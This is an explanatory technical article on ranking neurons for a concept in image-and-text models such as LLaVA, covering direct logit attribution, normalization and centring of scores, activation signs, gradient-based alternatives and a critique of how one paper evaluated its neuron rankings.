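# Ranking neurons for a concept in multimodal models: direct logit attribution, ablation and the choice of a top-k cutoff

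## Neurons and word prediction in an image-and-text model

A multimodal language model is a neural network that takes images as well as text and produces text. Given a photograph and a request to describe it, the model generates a caption one piece at a time. Interpretability researchers study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, including which parts of the network produce a given word. They often score each neuron, an individual hidden unit of the network, for a word such as "dog" and report the few with the highest scores.

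*Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) shows five neurons, with the words each most promotes, for a photograph that the model LLaVA captioned as a large, fluffy white dog on a wooden deck. Neuron 2461 of layer 27 (L27.U2461) most promotes "dog", "dogs" and "Dog". Another, L17.U2406, promotes "animal" and "animals". It is easy to read too much into these lists. Their meaning depends on what a neuron adds to the computation and how the model finally produces a word.

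### From a photograph to the next word

LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) consists of an image encoder, a language model and a connection between them. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) took the encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match images with text. The encoder divides the image into square patches and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In the version Pan and colleagues studied, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

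The connection is a matrix $W$, called the projection. It converts each patch vector into an image token, a vector of the length the language model uses for its words (5,120 numbers in that version). A token is one item in the language model's input or output; in text, it is a word or a fragment of a word. The image tokens and the tokens of the written prompt form one sequence, and the language model applies the same layers to all of them. It then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Pan and colleagues always added the most probable token to the sequence and ran the model again for the next one.

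Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first adjusted only the projection, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then adjusted the projection and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. They kept the encoder's weights fixed throughout. The neurons in LLaVA's language model therefore came from a text-only model and changed somewhat as the model learned to handle images.

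The later LLaVA-1.5 has the same overall design with different components. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the single projection matrix with a small two-layer network. The 7B version (about seven billion weights) pairs a 24-layer CLIP encoder for 336-pixel images with a 32-layer language model called Vicuna. In all these models, the image enters the language model only at its input, but *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) tries a variant that feeds image features into every fourth layer.

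In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) tested whether the projection already translates images into words, so that a patch of dog reaches the language model as something close to the word "dog". Working with a model related to LLaVA, they replaced each projected image vector with its five nearest vocabulary tokens. They then used CLIPScore to measure how well those tokens matched the image. The tokens scored 19.17, random vectors treated the same way scored 19.22, and the model's own captions scored 23.62. The translation into words therefore seems to happen inside the language model, which is a good reason to look for it in the neurons there. This may not carry over to LLaVA, because the image encoder in that experiment had no training on language, whereas LLaVA's encoder, CLIP, had a great deal.

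### What a neuron adds

Inside the language model, every token position has its own vector, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at some position after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{attn}_\ell + m_\ell .$$

The term $\mathrm{attn}_\ell$ is the output of the attention layer, which moves information between positions. The term $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. Information about the dog starts at the image positions, but the model predicts the next word at the last position, so attention has to carry that information there.

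A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. At each position it computes a single number, its activation $a_i$. It also has a write vector $w_i$, which training has fixed and which is the same for every input. The neuron's addition to the residual stream is the one multiplied by the other, and the feed-forward layer's output is the sum over all its neurons:

$$m_\ell = \sum_i a_i\, w_i .$$

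How the activation comes about differs between model families. GPT-J, the text-only model in Schwettmann and colleagues' experiment, takes one weighted sum of the neuron's inputs and passes it through a curve that barely dips below zero. Its neurons are either active or close to silent. Vicuna is a fine-tuned derivative of LLaMA, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes, and Llama-type models have a gated feed-forward layer. Each neuron in such a layer has two sets of input weights, $g_i$ and $v_i$. With $x$ for the residual stream after a rescaling step,

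$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,\times\,(v_i \cdot x).$$

SiLU returns large positive inputs almost unchanged and never falls below about −0.28. The first factor acts as a gate, and when it is near zero, the neuron adds almost nothing. The second factor can take either sign, so the activation can be strongly negative. A neuron with a negative activation adds its write vector in reverse, which lowers the scores of the words that the vector favours. The lists of favoured tokens that accompany published rankings ("dog", "dogs", "Dog") come from the write vector alone and don't show the activation's sign.

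The sum above holds only if "activation" means the whole product, but the literature is imprecise about this. Pan and colleagues write the feed-forward layer in the older ungated form, although their LLaVA model uses Llama 2, which is gated. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) take the output of the activation function as the neuron's activation. Read literally, that is only the SiLU factor.

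After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each vocabulary token (32,000 in the original LLaMA and in Llama 2). Each row yields one number, the token's logit. The softmax then turns the logits $s$ into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{s_v}} .$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "dog", "wolf" and "cat", with logits of 5, 4 and 3. The softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A neuron that adds 1 to the logit of "dog" alone raises its probability to 84%, but one that adds 1 to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged. The amount a neuron adds to a word's logit therefore doesn't determine its effect on the choice of word, even without interactions between neurons.

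### How many neurons there are

Xu and colleagues count 11,008 neurons in each of the 32 layers of the 7B LLaVA-1.5, or 352,256 in all. A top-five list keeps about 0.0014% of them, a list of a hundred 0.03%, and a list of a thousand less than 0.3%. The 13B language model in Pan and colleagues' LLaVA has 40 layers of 13,824 neurons, about 553,000 in total.

Neuron addresses don't carry over between these two models. In the 13B model, L31.U9192 promotes "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". The 7B model also has a neuron at that address, but there is no reason to expect it to be related to churches.

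Each neuron also has a separate activation at every position in the sequence, so one image and prompt produce several hundred activations per neuron. Researchers must choose which of these to use when scoring a neuron. Pan and colleagues use the activation at the last position, where the model predicts the next word, while Schwettmann and colleagues score neurons at the image patches.

### A token in place of a concept

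Models compute logits for tokens rather than concepts, so researchers score neurons for a concept such as a dog by using a token that stands for it, usually from a noun in the caption the model has just produced. Pan and colleagues identified the nouns with a standard language-processing tool and scored the neurons for each one. According to the *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann and colleagues used only the first noun of each caption, because earlier words in the caption have less influence on it. When a noun consisted of several tokens, both groups used the first.

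The first token of a word can be a poor guide to the word. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a LLaVA caption mentions a greenhouse, and two of the highest-scoring neurons for "greenhouse" promote colours ("red", "green", "yellow" and "blue" for one, "white", "silver" and "brown" for the other). Presumably the model splits the word after "green", and these neurons have to do with colour. For "flytrap", in the same caption, the top neurons promote assorted words, mostly beginning with f, such as "fig", "float", "file" and "Frederick". The top neuron for "toy" in another image promotes "to", "To" and "TO", so it may have more to do with the preposition than with toys.

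Synonyms cause a different problem because each has its own logit. For the same photograph of a red motorcycle parked on grass, LLaVA's output placed the motorcycle near a "beach", while mPLUG-Owl2's placed it near the "ocean". Comparing "the neurons for the shore" across the two models would therefore mean comparing neurons for two different tokens. Even within a single model, "dog", "dogs" and "puppy" have separate logits, so a neuron that favours only "puppy" gets no credit in a ranking for "dog".

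The method also misses anything in the picture that nouns don't name. Pan and colleagues used only nouns because some of the other tokens in a caption can't easily be traced to the image. That is sensible, but it excludes "fluffy" and "white" from the caption of the dog. A texture, a camera angle or the arrangement of objects in a scene may have no single token, and in that case a ranking by token can't find the neurons that respond to it.

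### What "multimodal neuron" has meant

The term "multimodal neuron" comes from neuroscience. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues described single neurons in the human brain that responded to one person or theme in whatever form it appeared. The best-known one responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported units of the same kind in CLIP. OpenAI's summary of that work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes one unit that responded to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. These units are in an image encoder, so they receive only pixels, even when the pixels spell a word, and they produce no text. "Multimodal" referred to the different forms of a concept that made them respond.

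According to the same summary, CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no tidy set of neurons for parts of the concept, such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons. A ranking of single neurons will still return a top five for such a concept.

Schwettmann and colleagues applied the term "multimodal neuron" to neurons inside a language model. They studied GPT-J, which had been trained only on text. Its weights were kept fixed, and a single trained linear layer fed it image vectors. They selected neurons with a gradient-based score. One of these, L14.U2019, was active on the parts of an image that showed horses, and its write vector favoured words about horses. "Multimodal" here means that an image feature activates the neuron and the neuron adds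 related words to the output. Pan and colleagues used the term in roughly the same sense for LLaVA and two similar models, and *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) builds on this meaning but uses the name "multi-modal knowledge neurons".

Xu and colleagues define "multi-modal neuron" differently again. They take the 50 samples on which a neuron is most active and count a sample as multi-modal if the neuron responds strongly to several of its image tokens and several of its text tokens. A neuron with mostly such samples leans toward being a multi-modal neuron. This definition doesn't depend on what the neuron writes. Pan's group and Xu's group both report multi-modal neurons in versions of LLaVA, but their definitions don't require these to be the same neurons.

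### Three questions for one ranking

Readers of a ranked list tend to take it as an answer to three questions at once, and the answers can differ.

Direct logit attribution shows whether a neuron pushes the model's prediction toward a word, using only the neuron's activation, its write vector and the unembedding row for the word's token. It needs one run of the unmodified model.

To test whether the output depends on a neuron, one has to change the neuron, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and see what the model then produces. A neuron can push toward "dog" and still be unnecessary if many others push the same way. A neuron in an early layer may write nothing in the direction of "dog" but still supply something that later layers need to produce the word.

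Work on a single image and a single word cannot establish whether a neuron is specific to the concept. In Pan and colleagues' ranking for "toy", the third neuron is L39.U212, and the tokens it promotes most include the digit 1, a hyphen, a line break and an opening bracket. The same neuron ranks first for a photograph of a church when they sort neurons only by the size of their activation. By their score it does promote "toy", but it seems to be strongly active on all sorts of images.

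Schwettmann and colleagues recognized that their method might pick out neurons that are highly active on all images. To check, they took the top neurons for each of ten image categories and measured their activation on new images from all ten. The neurons were more active on their own category than on the others, which is evidence of specificity. They ran a separate experiment to test whether the captions depended on the neurons.

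## How direct logit attribution scores a neuron

Direct logit attribution (DLA) assigns each neuron its share of a word's logit. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum, and the logit is a linear function of that sum except for the final rescaling.

### From the residual sum to a score

At the last position, the residual stream after all $L$ layers consists of the embedding $h_0$ of the last input token plus everything the layers have added:

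$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{attn}_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_\ell .$$

Pan and colleagues leave out the final rescaling at this stage. The logit of a token $t$ is then the dot product of $h_L$ with $u_t$, the token's row of the unembedding. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, and each feed-forward output $m_\ell$ is itself a sum over neurons, so

$$s_t = u_t\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell} u_t\cdot \mathrm{attn}_\ell + \sum_{\ell}\sum_i a_{\ell,i}\,(w_{\ell,i}\cdot u_t).$$

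Every term in the double sum belongs to a single neuron. That term is the neuron's contribution score for the token:

$$c_{\ell,i}(t) = a_{\ell,i}\,(w_{\ell,i}\cdot u_t).$$

The dot product $w_{\ell,i}\cdot u_t$ is the neuron's projection on the token. It is the same for every image, so only the activation varies with the input.

A high score needs both some activation and some projection, but a large value of one can make up for a small value of the other. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same score on the image-and-text models InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. A barely active neuron with a large projection can outrank a very active one with a small projection, so the paper's description of high-scoring neurons as more likely to be activated during generation isn't quite right.

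The method takes little compute. For one word in the 13B LLaVA, it takes about 553,000 dot products between vectors of 5,120 numbers, or 2.8 billion multiplications, which is roughly a fifth of the arithmetic the language model does to process one more token. Pan and colleagues present this low compute as an advantage over Schwettmann and colleagues' method, which requires gradients.

### From scores to a ranking

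The activations for each noun come from the position just before it, so in "a large, fluffy white dog" the scores for "dog" use the activations at "white". Pan and colleagues then rank the neurons of all layers together by score and call the highest-scoring ones multi-modal neurons. They don't adjust for the layer a neuron is in.

Sorting scores in descending order puts the neurons that lower the word's logit most at the bottom, so a top-k cutoff leaves them out. These neurons may still matter a good deal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found in a text-only model of seven billion weights that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the logit of the most likely token. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found in 12 text-only models, including Llama-2-7B, that neurons in later layers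 tend to remove from the residual stream the direction they detect in it. Fu and colleagues write that a score of higher *magnitude* means more influence on the prediction, but they too keep the neurons with the highest signed scores. Sorting by magnitude could also place suppressing neurons near the top.

### Attention and earlier positions

The double sum covers only part of the logit. The attention layers also contribute terms, $u_t\cdot\mathrm{attn}_\ell$, which Pan and colleagues leave out to focus on the feed-forward layers. They list this as a limitation, since attention may also help to identify what is in the image. A ranking of neurons therefore can't show whether neurons or attention contributed more to the logit for "dog".

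The sum has no terms for earlier positions. A neuron active on the image patches showing the dog can influence the word only through attention, so its influence appears in the terms for attention or later neurons and is not included in its own score.

No one has directly measured how much this leaves out in LLaVA, but *ADAG* (2026) measured it in the text-only Llama 3.1 8B. Using 100 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens, it found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to each next-token prediction, including contributions routed through attention. In the lowest layer, that neuron was at an earlier position more than half of the time, and the share fell in higher layers. The problem could well be worse in an image-captioning model, because all the information about the picture enters at earlier positions.

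### The final normalization

The final rescaling divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Llama-type models use an operation called RMSNorm for this. McGrath and colleagues' model does as well, and in their account the operation is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{g\odot h}{\sigma(h)}, \qquad \sigma(h)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vector, $g$ is a list of learned gains (one for each dimension), and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. McGrath and colleagues hold $\sigma$ at the value it had when the model made its prediction. With $\sigma$ constant, the logit is a sum again, and a neuron's share of it is

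$$c_{\ell,i}(t) = \frac{a_{\ell,i}\;w_{\ell,i}\cdot(g\odot u_t)}{\sigma(h_L)} .$$

Pan and colleagues' score lacks both $\sigma$ and $g$, and the two omissions have different consequences.

All neurons share the same $\sigma$ within one prediction, so dividing by it doesn't change their order, but it matters when researchers compare or average scores across images. A neuron with a raw score of 2 adds 2 to the logit if $\sigma$ is 1, but only 1 if $\sigma$ is 2. Averages of raw scores therefore give extra weight to images on which the residual stream is large, and comparing raw scores between models makes even less sense. Pan and colleagues report a raw score of 5.1 for one InstructBLIP neuron and the word "knife", but because that score hasn't been divided by $\sigma$, it doesn't mean that the neuron adds 5.1 to the logit.

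The gains can change how neurons rank within a single prediction. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and a token's unembedding row is (1, 1). One neuron adds (1, 0) and another adds (0, 0.8). Without gains, they score 1 and 0.8. With gains of 0.5 and 1 on the two dimensions, they score 0.5 and 0.8, so the second neuron ranks first. Multiplying the gains into the unembedding before computing scores corrects this. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a standard preparation step. Pan and colleagues' formula uses the unembedding without the gains, and they don't report how much the gains would change their rankings.

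A further complication is that $\sigma$ depends on the neurons. Removing a neuron changes the size of the residual stream slightly, and this rescales every logit. Let $v$ be the vector the neuron adds, and let $s_t$ be the token's logit. For small $v$, removing the neuron lowers the logit by about

$$c_{\ell,i}(t) \;-\; s_t\,\frac{v\cdot h_L}{\lVert h_L\rVert^2},$$

with $c_{\ell,i}(t)$ in its normalized form. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the logit is 20, the neuron's score is 0.5, and its vector accounts for 1% of the residual stream along the stream's own direction. Removing it lowers the logit by about 0.3. Both terms grow in proportion to the activation, so the relative error doesn't shrink for small neurons.

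Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small, a text-only model. For every attention head on 1,000 sequences, they compared DLA at a fixed scale with the exact change in the correct token's logit. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the effect, with a 95% interval of 30% to 66%. The discrepancy was zero in a version of the model they had retrained to work without normalization.

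That is a large error, but it concerns attention heads, and the error may be smaller for a typical neuron. Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons in the last layer of the same model with their average values, once with the scale fixed and once with it free to change. The effect on the model's loss was about the same in both cases for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but very different for six unusual ones. These "entropy neurons" have large write vectors that point in directions the unembedding almost entirely cancels, so DLA gives them scores close to zero. They enlarge the residual stream, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident. Stolfo and colleagues also found such neurons in Llama 2 7B, the text-only model from which mPLUG-Owl2's language model comes. Removing them there seldom changes the predicted token, so missing them matters little in a ranking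 for "dog", though it would matter a lot in a study of why the model is unsure that the animal is a dog.

Papers define "direct effect" in two ways. McGrath et al. and Stolfo et al. hold $\sigma$ fixed, so normalized DLA exactly matches the direct effect of removing a neuron's whole output. Baroni et al. include the change in $\sigma$, so DLA only approximates the effect.

### Centring the score

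If a neuron raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, as in the earlier example with "dog", "wolf" and "cat", but the neuron's raw score still includes that increase. The invented example below uses three neurons and the word "dog".

| Neuron | Activation | Projection on "dog" | Raw score | Mean projection over the vocabulary | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
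| A | 4.0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| B | 10 | 0.12 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

The raw scores rank the neurons A, B, C. But B raises the logit for "dog" by 1.2 and the average token's logit by 1.0, so it favours "dog" over the average token by only 0.2. After subtracting each neuron's average effect across the vocabulary, B falls below C, which is barely active.

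The centred score replaces the token's unembedding row with its difference from the average row $\bar u$:

$$c^{\,\mathrm{centred}}_{\ell,i}(t) = a_{\ell,i}\;w_{\ell,i}\cdot(u_t-\bar u).$$

McGrath and colleagues centre all their logits this way. Centring takes almost no compute, and there seems to be no good reason to skip it.

The plain average treats all 32,000 tokens alike, including thousands that have almost no probability at that point in a caption. Researchers can instead score a neuron on a logit difference, such as "dog" minus "cat", by using $u_{\text{dog}}-u_{\text{cat}}$ in place of $u_t$. They can also subtract an average weighted by the model's probabilities. If the neuron changes the logits only slightly, the resulting score is approximately the change in the word's log probability.

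Centring on the plain average also does not remove a general push toward common words. Stolfo and colleagues found "token frequency neurons" in text-only models, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Such a neuron can get a positive centred score for "dog" because "dog" is a fairly common word. Its effect would mostly cancel in the difference between the "dog" and "cat" logits, since the two words are about equally common.

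A logit difference measures only how much a neuron favours one word over another, so the score depends on the rival word. Pan and colleagues' figures include an example. L27.U2461, the top neuron in their list for the fluffy white dog, is also LLaVA's top neuron for "cat" in a picture of a cat wearing a birthday hat, though its five most favoured tokens have nothing to do with cats. Its write vector probably raises "cat" as well, somewhat less than "dog". If so, the neuron would rank high for "dog" minus "bridge" and much lower for "dog" minus "cat". The plain score doesn't show that "dog neuron" is too specific a label.

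L39.U212, the neuron whose favoured tokens are mostly punctuation, looks like a candidate for centring. It is among LLaVA's top four neurons for "toy", "dirt", "fence" and "fists", which come from three different pictures. A common shift could produce that pattern, but so could scoring each word by its first token. "Fence" and "fists" share three of their top four neurons, presumably because the model splits both words after the f, so L39.U212 may just favour short fragments. The mean projection of its write vector would distinguish between these explanations, but Pan and colleagues don't report it.

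### Signs and lists of favoured tokens

A neuron's score is its activation times its projection on the token, so the score is positive when both are negative. A neuron with an activation of −4 and a projection on "dog" of −0.5 scores 2.0, so it promotes "dog" as strongly as neuron A above. But the usual list of a neuron's top tokens ranks them by projection. "Dog" would be near the bottom of that list, and the tokens at the top would be those the neuron is suppressing when its activation is negative.

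In gated models, the sign of a write vector is partly arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both a neuron's ungated input weights and its write vector leaves its behaviour unchanged, because the activation also changes sign and its product with the write vector stays the same. Two models could therefore behave identically on every input, with the same contribution scores, even though a neuron's list of favoured tokens makes it appear to promote church words in one model and suppress them in the other. A list that takes the sign of the activation into account avoids this problem.

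This may explain some puzzling entries in published rankings. InstructBLIP captioned one of Pan and colleagues' images as a miniature figurine with a knife. The third-ranked neuron for "figurine" is L31.U3824, whose favoured tokens include "anyway", "whenever" and "meant". It also ranks second for "pitcher" in a picture of a pitcher plant. If its activation is negative in both cases, the listed tokens are ones whose logits it lowers. If its activation is positive, it may be one of the neurons that raise many logits at once. The published table gives the scores and favoured tokens but no activations, so readers can't tell which is true.

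### What Pan and colleagues found

Pan and colleagues applied the uncentred, unnormalized score to three models: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. The last two have language models with seven billion weights and use an extra module to compress the image before it reaches the language model. InstructBLIP's module reduces each image to 32 image tokens, whereas LLaVA uses 256. The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 images from the SBU Captions Dataset, a collection of over a million captioned photographs from Flickr. They gave all three models the prompt "Describe the image in few words" and started each answer with "An image of".

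For comparison, Pan and colleagues ranked neurons in two other ways. The first used Schwettmann and colleagues' gradient-based score, which has a separate value for every image patch, and kept each neuron's highest value over the patches. The second used only the size of the activation at the last position, with no reference to any word.

In all three models, the top neurons by DLA were mostly in the higher layers. This is probably partly because DLA doesn't count the effects early neurons have on the output through later layers. The top neurons sometimes include early ones, such as L6.U5351 for the white dog.

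The pattern also has exceptions. Fu and colleagues asked their models about particular people and objects, first in text alone and then with a picture. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, the high-scoring neurons were mostly in deep layers in both cases. In InstructBLIP, they were in deep layers for text-only questions but shifted noticeably toward shallower ones with an image. Pan and colleagues had found them in InstructBLIP's deeper layers for captions. The two studies used different prompts and scored different words, so the location of the top neurons seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

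The ranking methods pick neurons that favour different tokens. For LLaVA's caption of a church in the snow, direct logit attribution's top three neurons for "church" are L31.U9192, described earlier, L34.U8761 ("religious", "religion", "Catholic") and L39.U9669 ("Church", "Luther", "Bishop"). Ranking by activation alone gives L39.U212, followed by a neuron that favours "Kennedy" and assorted fragments and another that favours runs of dashes and underscores. The gradient method's top three for LLaVA include a neuron that favours "backwards" and one that favours commas and "bird". The gradient method does better on mPLUG-Owl2, where it picks one neuron for "church" and another for "snow", "ice" and "winter", which relate to the photograph but not to the word being scored.

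Pan and colleagues quantified such impressions by taking the top ten neurons for each concept and comparing the ten tokens each neuron promotes most with the concept word. Their main measure was BERTScore, which uses a language model to rate how similar two texts are in meaning.

| Model | Direct logit attribution | Gradient method | Activation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.794 | 0.652 | 0.236 |
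| InstructBLIP | 0.726 | 0.339 | 0.626 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.730 | 0.620 | 0.360 |

DLA ranks first in every row, while the scores in the other two columns are erratic. In InstructBLIP, ranking by activation alone scores 0.626, although its top neurons for "church" promote emoticons and words like "anyway", "restored" and "overwrite". A measure on which such lists score fairly well can't be very precise. On MoverScore, a related measure, the three methods are much closer together in LLaVA, at 0.730, 0.678 and 0.664.

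Pan and colleagues also tested whether the neurons are specific to their concepts. They took the top neuron for each image and averaged its contribution scores over $m$ "related" tokens and, separately, over $m$ random tokens from the vocabulary. They call the result S@m. With $m = 1$, LLaVA scored 3.549 for related tokens and 0.018 for random ones. The scores were 2.504 and 0.005 for InstructBLIP, and 1.949 and 0.002 for mPLUG-Owl2.

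### How much of this evidence is built in

The BERTScore comparison is partly circular. DLA ranks a neuron for "church" by its activation times its projection on "church". The test then measures how closely the tokens on which the neuron has its largest projections resemble "church". DLA therefore tends to select neurons that do well on the test. Activation alone doesn't use the projection, and the gradient method doesn't rank neurons by it, so both are at a disadvantage.

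One control would be to rank neurons by their projection on "church" and ignore the activation. This ranking needs no image, so it would return much the same neurons for a photograph of a church as for a blank page, and their word lists would very likely be full of church words. If it scored 0.794 or higher, the BERTScore result would not be evidence about how LLaVA handles pictures. Pan and colleagues don't report such a control. Until someone runs it, the semantic scores are best taken as confirmation that the formula finds active neurons that write toward the word, as intended.

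S@1 has the same weakness in a stronger form. The "related" tokens are the ones each neuron promotes most, so S@1 compares a neuron's top token with a random one. Almost any neuron passes this test, because even if its projections were random noise, the largest of 32,000 draws from a bell curve would be about four standard deviations above the average. The concept in the picture is used only to select the neuron. L39.U98, the top neuron for "toy", promotes the token "to" most, and it could pass because of that token alone.

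The averages for random tokens also don't show how strongly a neuron affects other words. Large increases and decreases in their logits cancel out in an average, so a neuron with an average near zero can still have large effects on thousands of tokens.

Pan and colleagues also tested specificity with real concepts. For several pictures, they took the top neuron for each noun in the caption and scored it for the other nouns. In LLaVA's caption of a hotel lobby, the normalized scores for a neuron's own noun run from 0.14 to 1.00, and no score for another noun exceeds 0.03. This is a better test than S@1, but selection helps here too, because the top neuron for "lobby" was chosen for having the highest "lobby" score in the whole model. The comparison also lacks close rivals. The top neuron for "cat", L27.U2461 again, easily passed when scored against "birthday", "cookie", "hat", "snack" and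 "table", but Pan and colleagues didn't score it against "dog", which would have been a real test.

The S@1 figures help with the questions about centring and signs. A neuron's average score over random tokens estimates the common shift that centring subtracts. In LLaVA this average was 0.018, while the related tokens scored several units. The common shift therefore seems to be small on average for neurons in first place, although shifts in opposite directions could cancel between neurons, and neurons further down the list may differ. If the researchers took the related tokens from the weights alone, a negative activation would make a neuron's score for its most related token negative. An average of 3.549 would be hard to reach if many of the top neurons had negative activations. Both problems can occur, but they probably affect the top neuron in LLaVA less often than the hundredth.

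Non-circular evidence requires a measurement that the score doesn't use. LLaVA's activations at the image patches qualify, because the score uses only the last position. Pan and colleagues averaged these activations over the top neurons for a word and laid the result over the photograph as a heat map. In their examples, the bright areas mostly cover the right object, such as the owl in a picture of an owl on a metal pole. This connects the neurons to the image, which the token lists can't do. However, the evidence is a handful of pictures with no summary statistic, and it covers only LLaVA because the other two models' image tokens don't form a square grid. The group's remaining evidence comes from disturbing or editing the top neurons' write vectors and reading the new captions.

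## Scores based on gradients, image changes and pathways

DLA leaves out a neuron's effects through later layers, and it requires a token that stands for the concept. Other scores avoid one or both of these limits but usually introduce a new one. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) divides neuron-level methods into gradient-based attribution and activation-based analysis, but some scores combine the two, and others also involve attention heads.

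### Activation times gradient

For a given image and word, Schwettmann and colleagues compute a score for every neuron at every image patch. It multiplies the neuron's value by the gradient of the word's logit with respect to that value:

$$g^{p}_{\ell,i}(t) = z^{p}_{\ell,i}\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial z^{p}_{\ell,i}} .$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's value at patch $p$ just before the activation function. The gradient is the rate at which the logit would rise if $z$ rose slightly, so the product estimates how much the logit would fall if $z$ were set to zero. Schwettmann and colleagues call this a rough heuristic, but it is fast because a single backward pass yields the gradients for all neurons and patches together, about 90 million in GPT-J with 196 image patches.

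The gradient covers routes that DLA ignores. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a neuron's activation at position $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial a^{p}_{\ell,i}} = w_{\ell,i}\cdot\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial h^{p}_{\ell}} .$$

If one again leaves out the final rescaling, the second factor at the last position is the unembedding row $u_t$ plus a term for the influence through later layers. DLA keeps only $u_t$, so Pan and colleagues' score, which is taken at this position, contains only direct effects. A neuron at an image patch can affect the word only through attention, so the second factor has no $u_t$ term there, and Schwettmann and colleagues' score, which is taken at the image patches, contains only indirect effects.

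Suppose neuron A has an activation of 3 at a patch showing the dog. Raising it by 1 raises the activation of neuron B, in a later layer at the last position, by 0.1, and B's projection on "dog" is 0.4. A's gradient is then 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and its score is 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. DLA gives A a score of 0 and counts the 0.12 as part of B's score. A gradient score for B would also include the 0.12, so gradient scores from different layers count the same influence more than once and don't add up to the logit.

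The gradient describes only small changes, and setting a neuron to zero isn't always a small change. GPT-J's activation function, GELU, shows the problem on a small scale. At $z = 1$ the neuron's activation is 0.84, but extrapolating the slope back to zero gives 1.08. At $z = -1$ the activation is −0.16 and the extrapolation gives 0.08, which has the wrong sign. Neurons with such small activations probably seldom reach the top of a ranking, and for large positive values the estimate is accurate at this step. Later layers can add further errors, whose size the score doesn't reveal. (Attribution patching uses the same kind of extrapolation to estimate what happens when an activation takes its value from another input.)

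Because each patch has its own score, one neuron can appear several times in a list. In the *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, the top 20 entries for one image include L8.U14504 ("upstairs", "homeowners", "apartments") at five patches, and the list contains only 15 different neurons. L9.U15864 is in the top 20 for five of the seven images listed, although its top tokens include "lihood" and "Advertisements". It seems to be generally active, like L39.U212 in LLaVA.

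In some analyses, Schwettmann and colleagues keep only neurons for which at least seven of the ten most favoured tokens are English words of three letters or more. This filter makes the lists more readable but removes half of the high-scoring neurons. A neuron can influence a caption without favouring readable tokens, especially in an early layer, where its write vector may mainly provide input to later layers. Most of their top-scoring neurons were in early layers, between 5 and 10 of GPT-J's 28.

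### Allowing for what the model already predicts

A neuron's DLA score doesn't depend on how likely the word already is when the neuron writes. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, take this into account by treating the residual stream at the neuron's own layer as if it were the final one. Let $x$ be the residual stream at the last position just after that layer's attention output, and let $v = a_i w_i$ be what the neuron adds. Their score is the increase in the word's log probability:

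$$\log p(t\mid x+v)-\log p(t\mid x) \;=\; u_t\cdot v \;-\; \log\sum_{s} p(s\mid x)\,e^{\,u_s\cdot v} .$$

Here $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability of the word $t$ after applying the unembedding and the softmax to $x$. The first term on the right is the DLA score. For a neuron with small effects, the second term is roughly its average effect on all tokens, weighted by their probabilities at that layer, so the score is a form of centred DLA.

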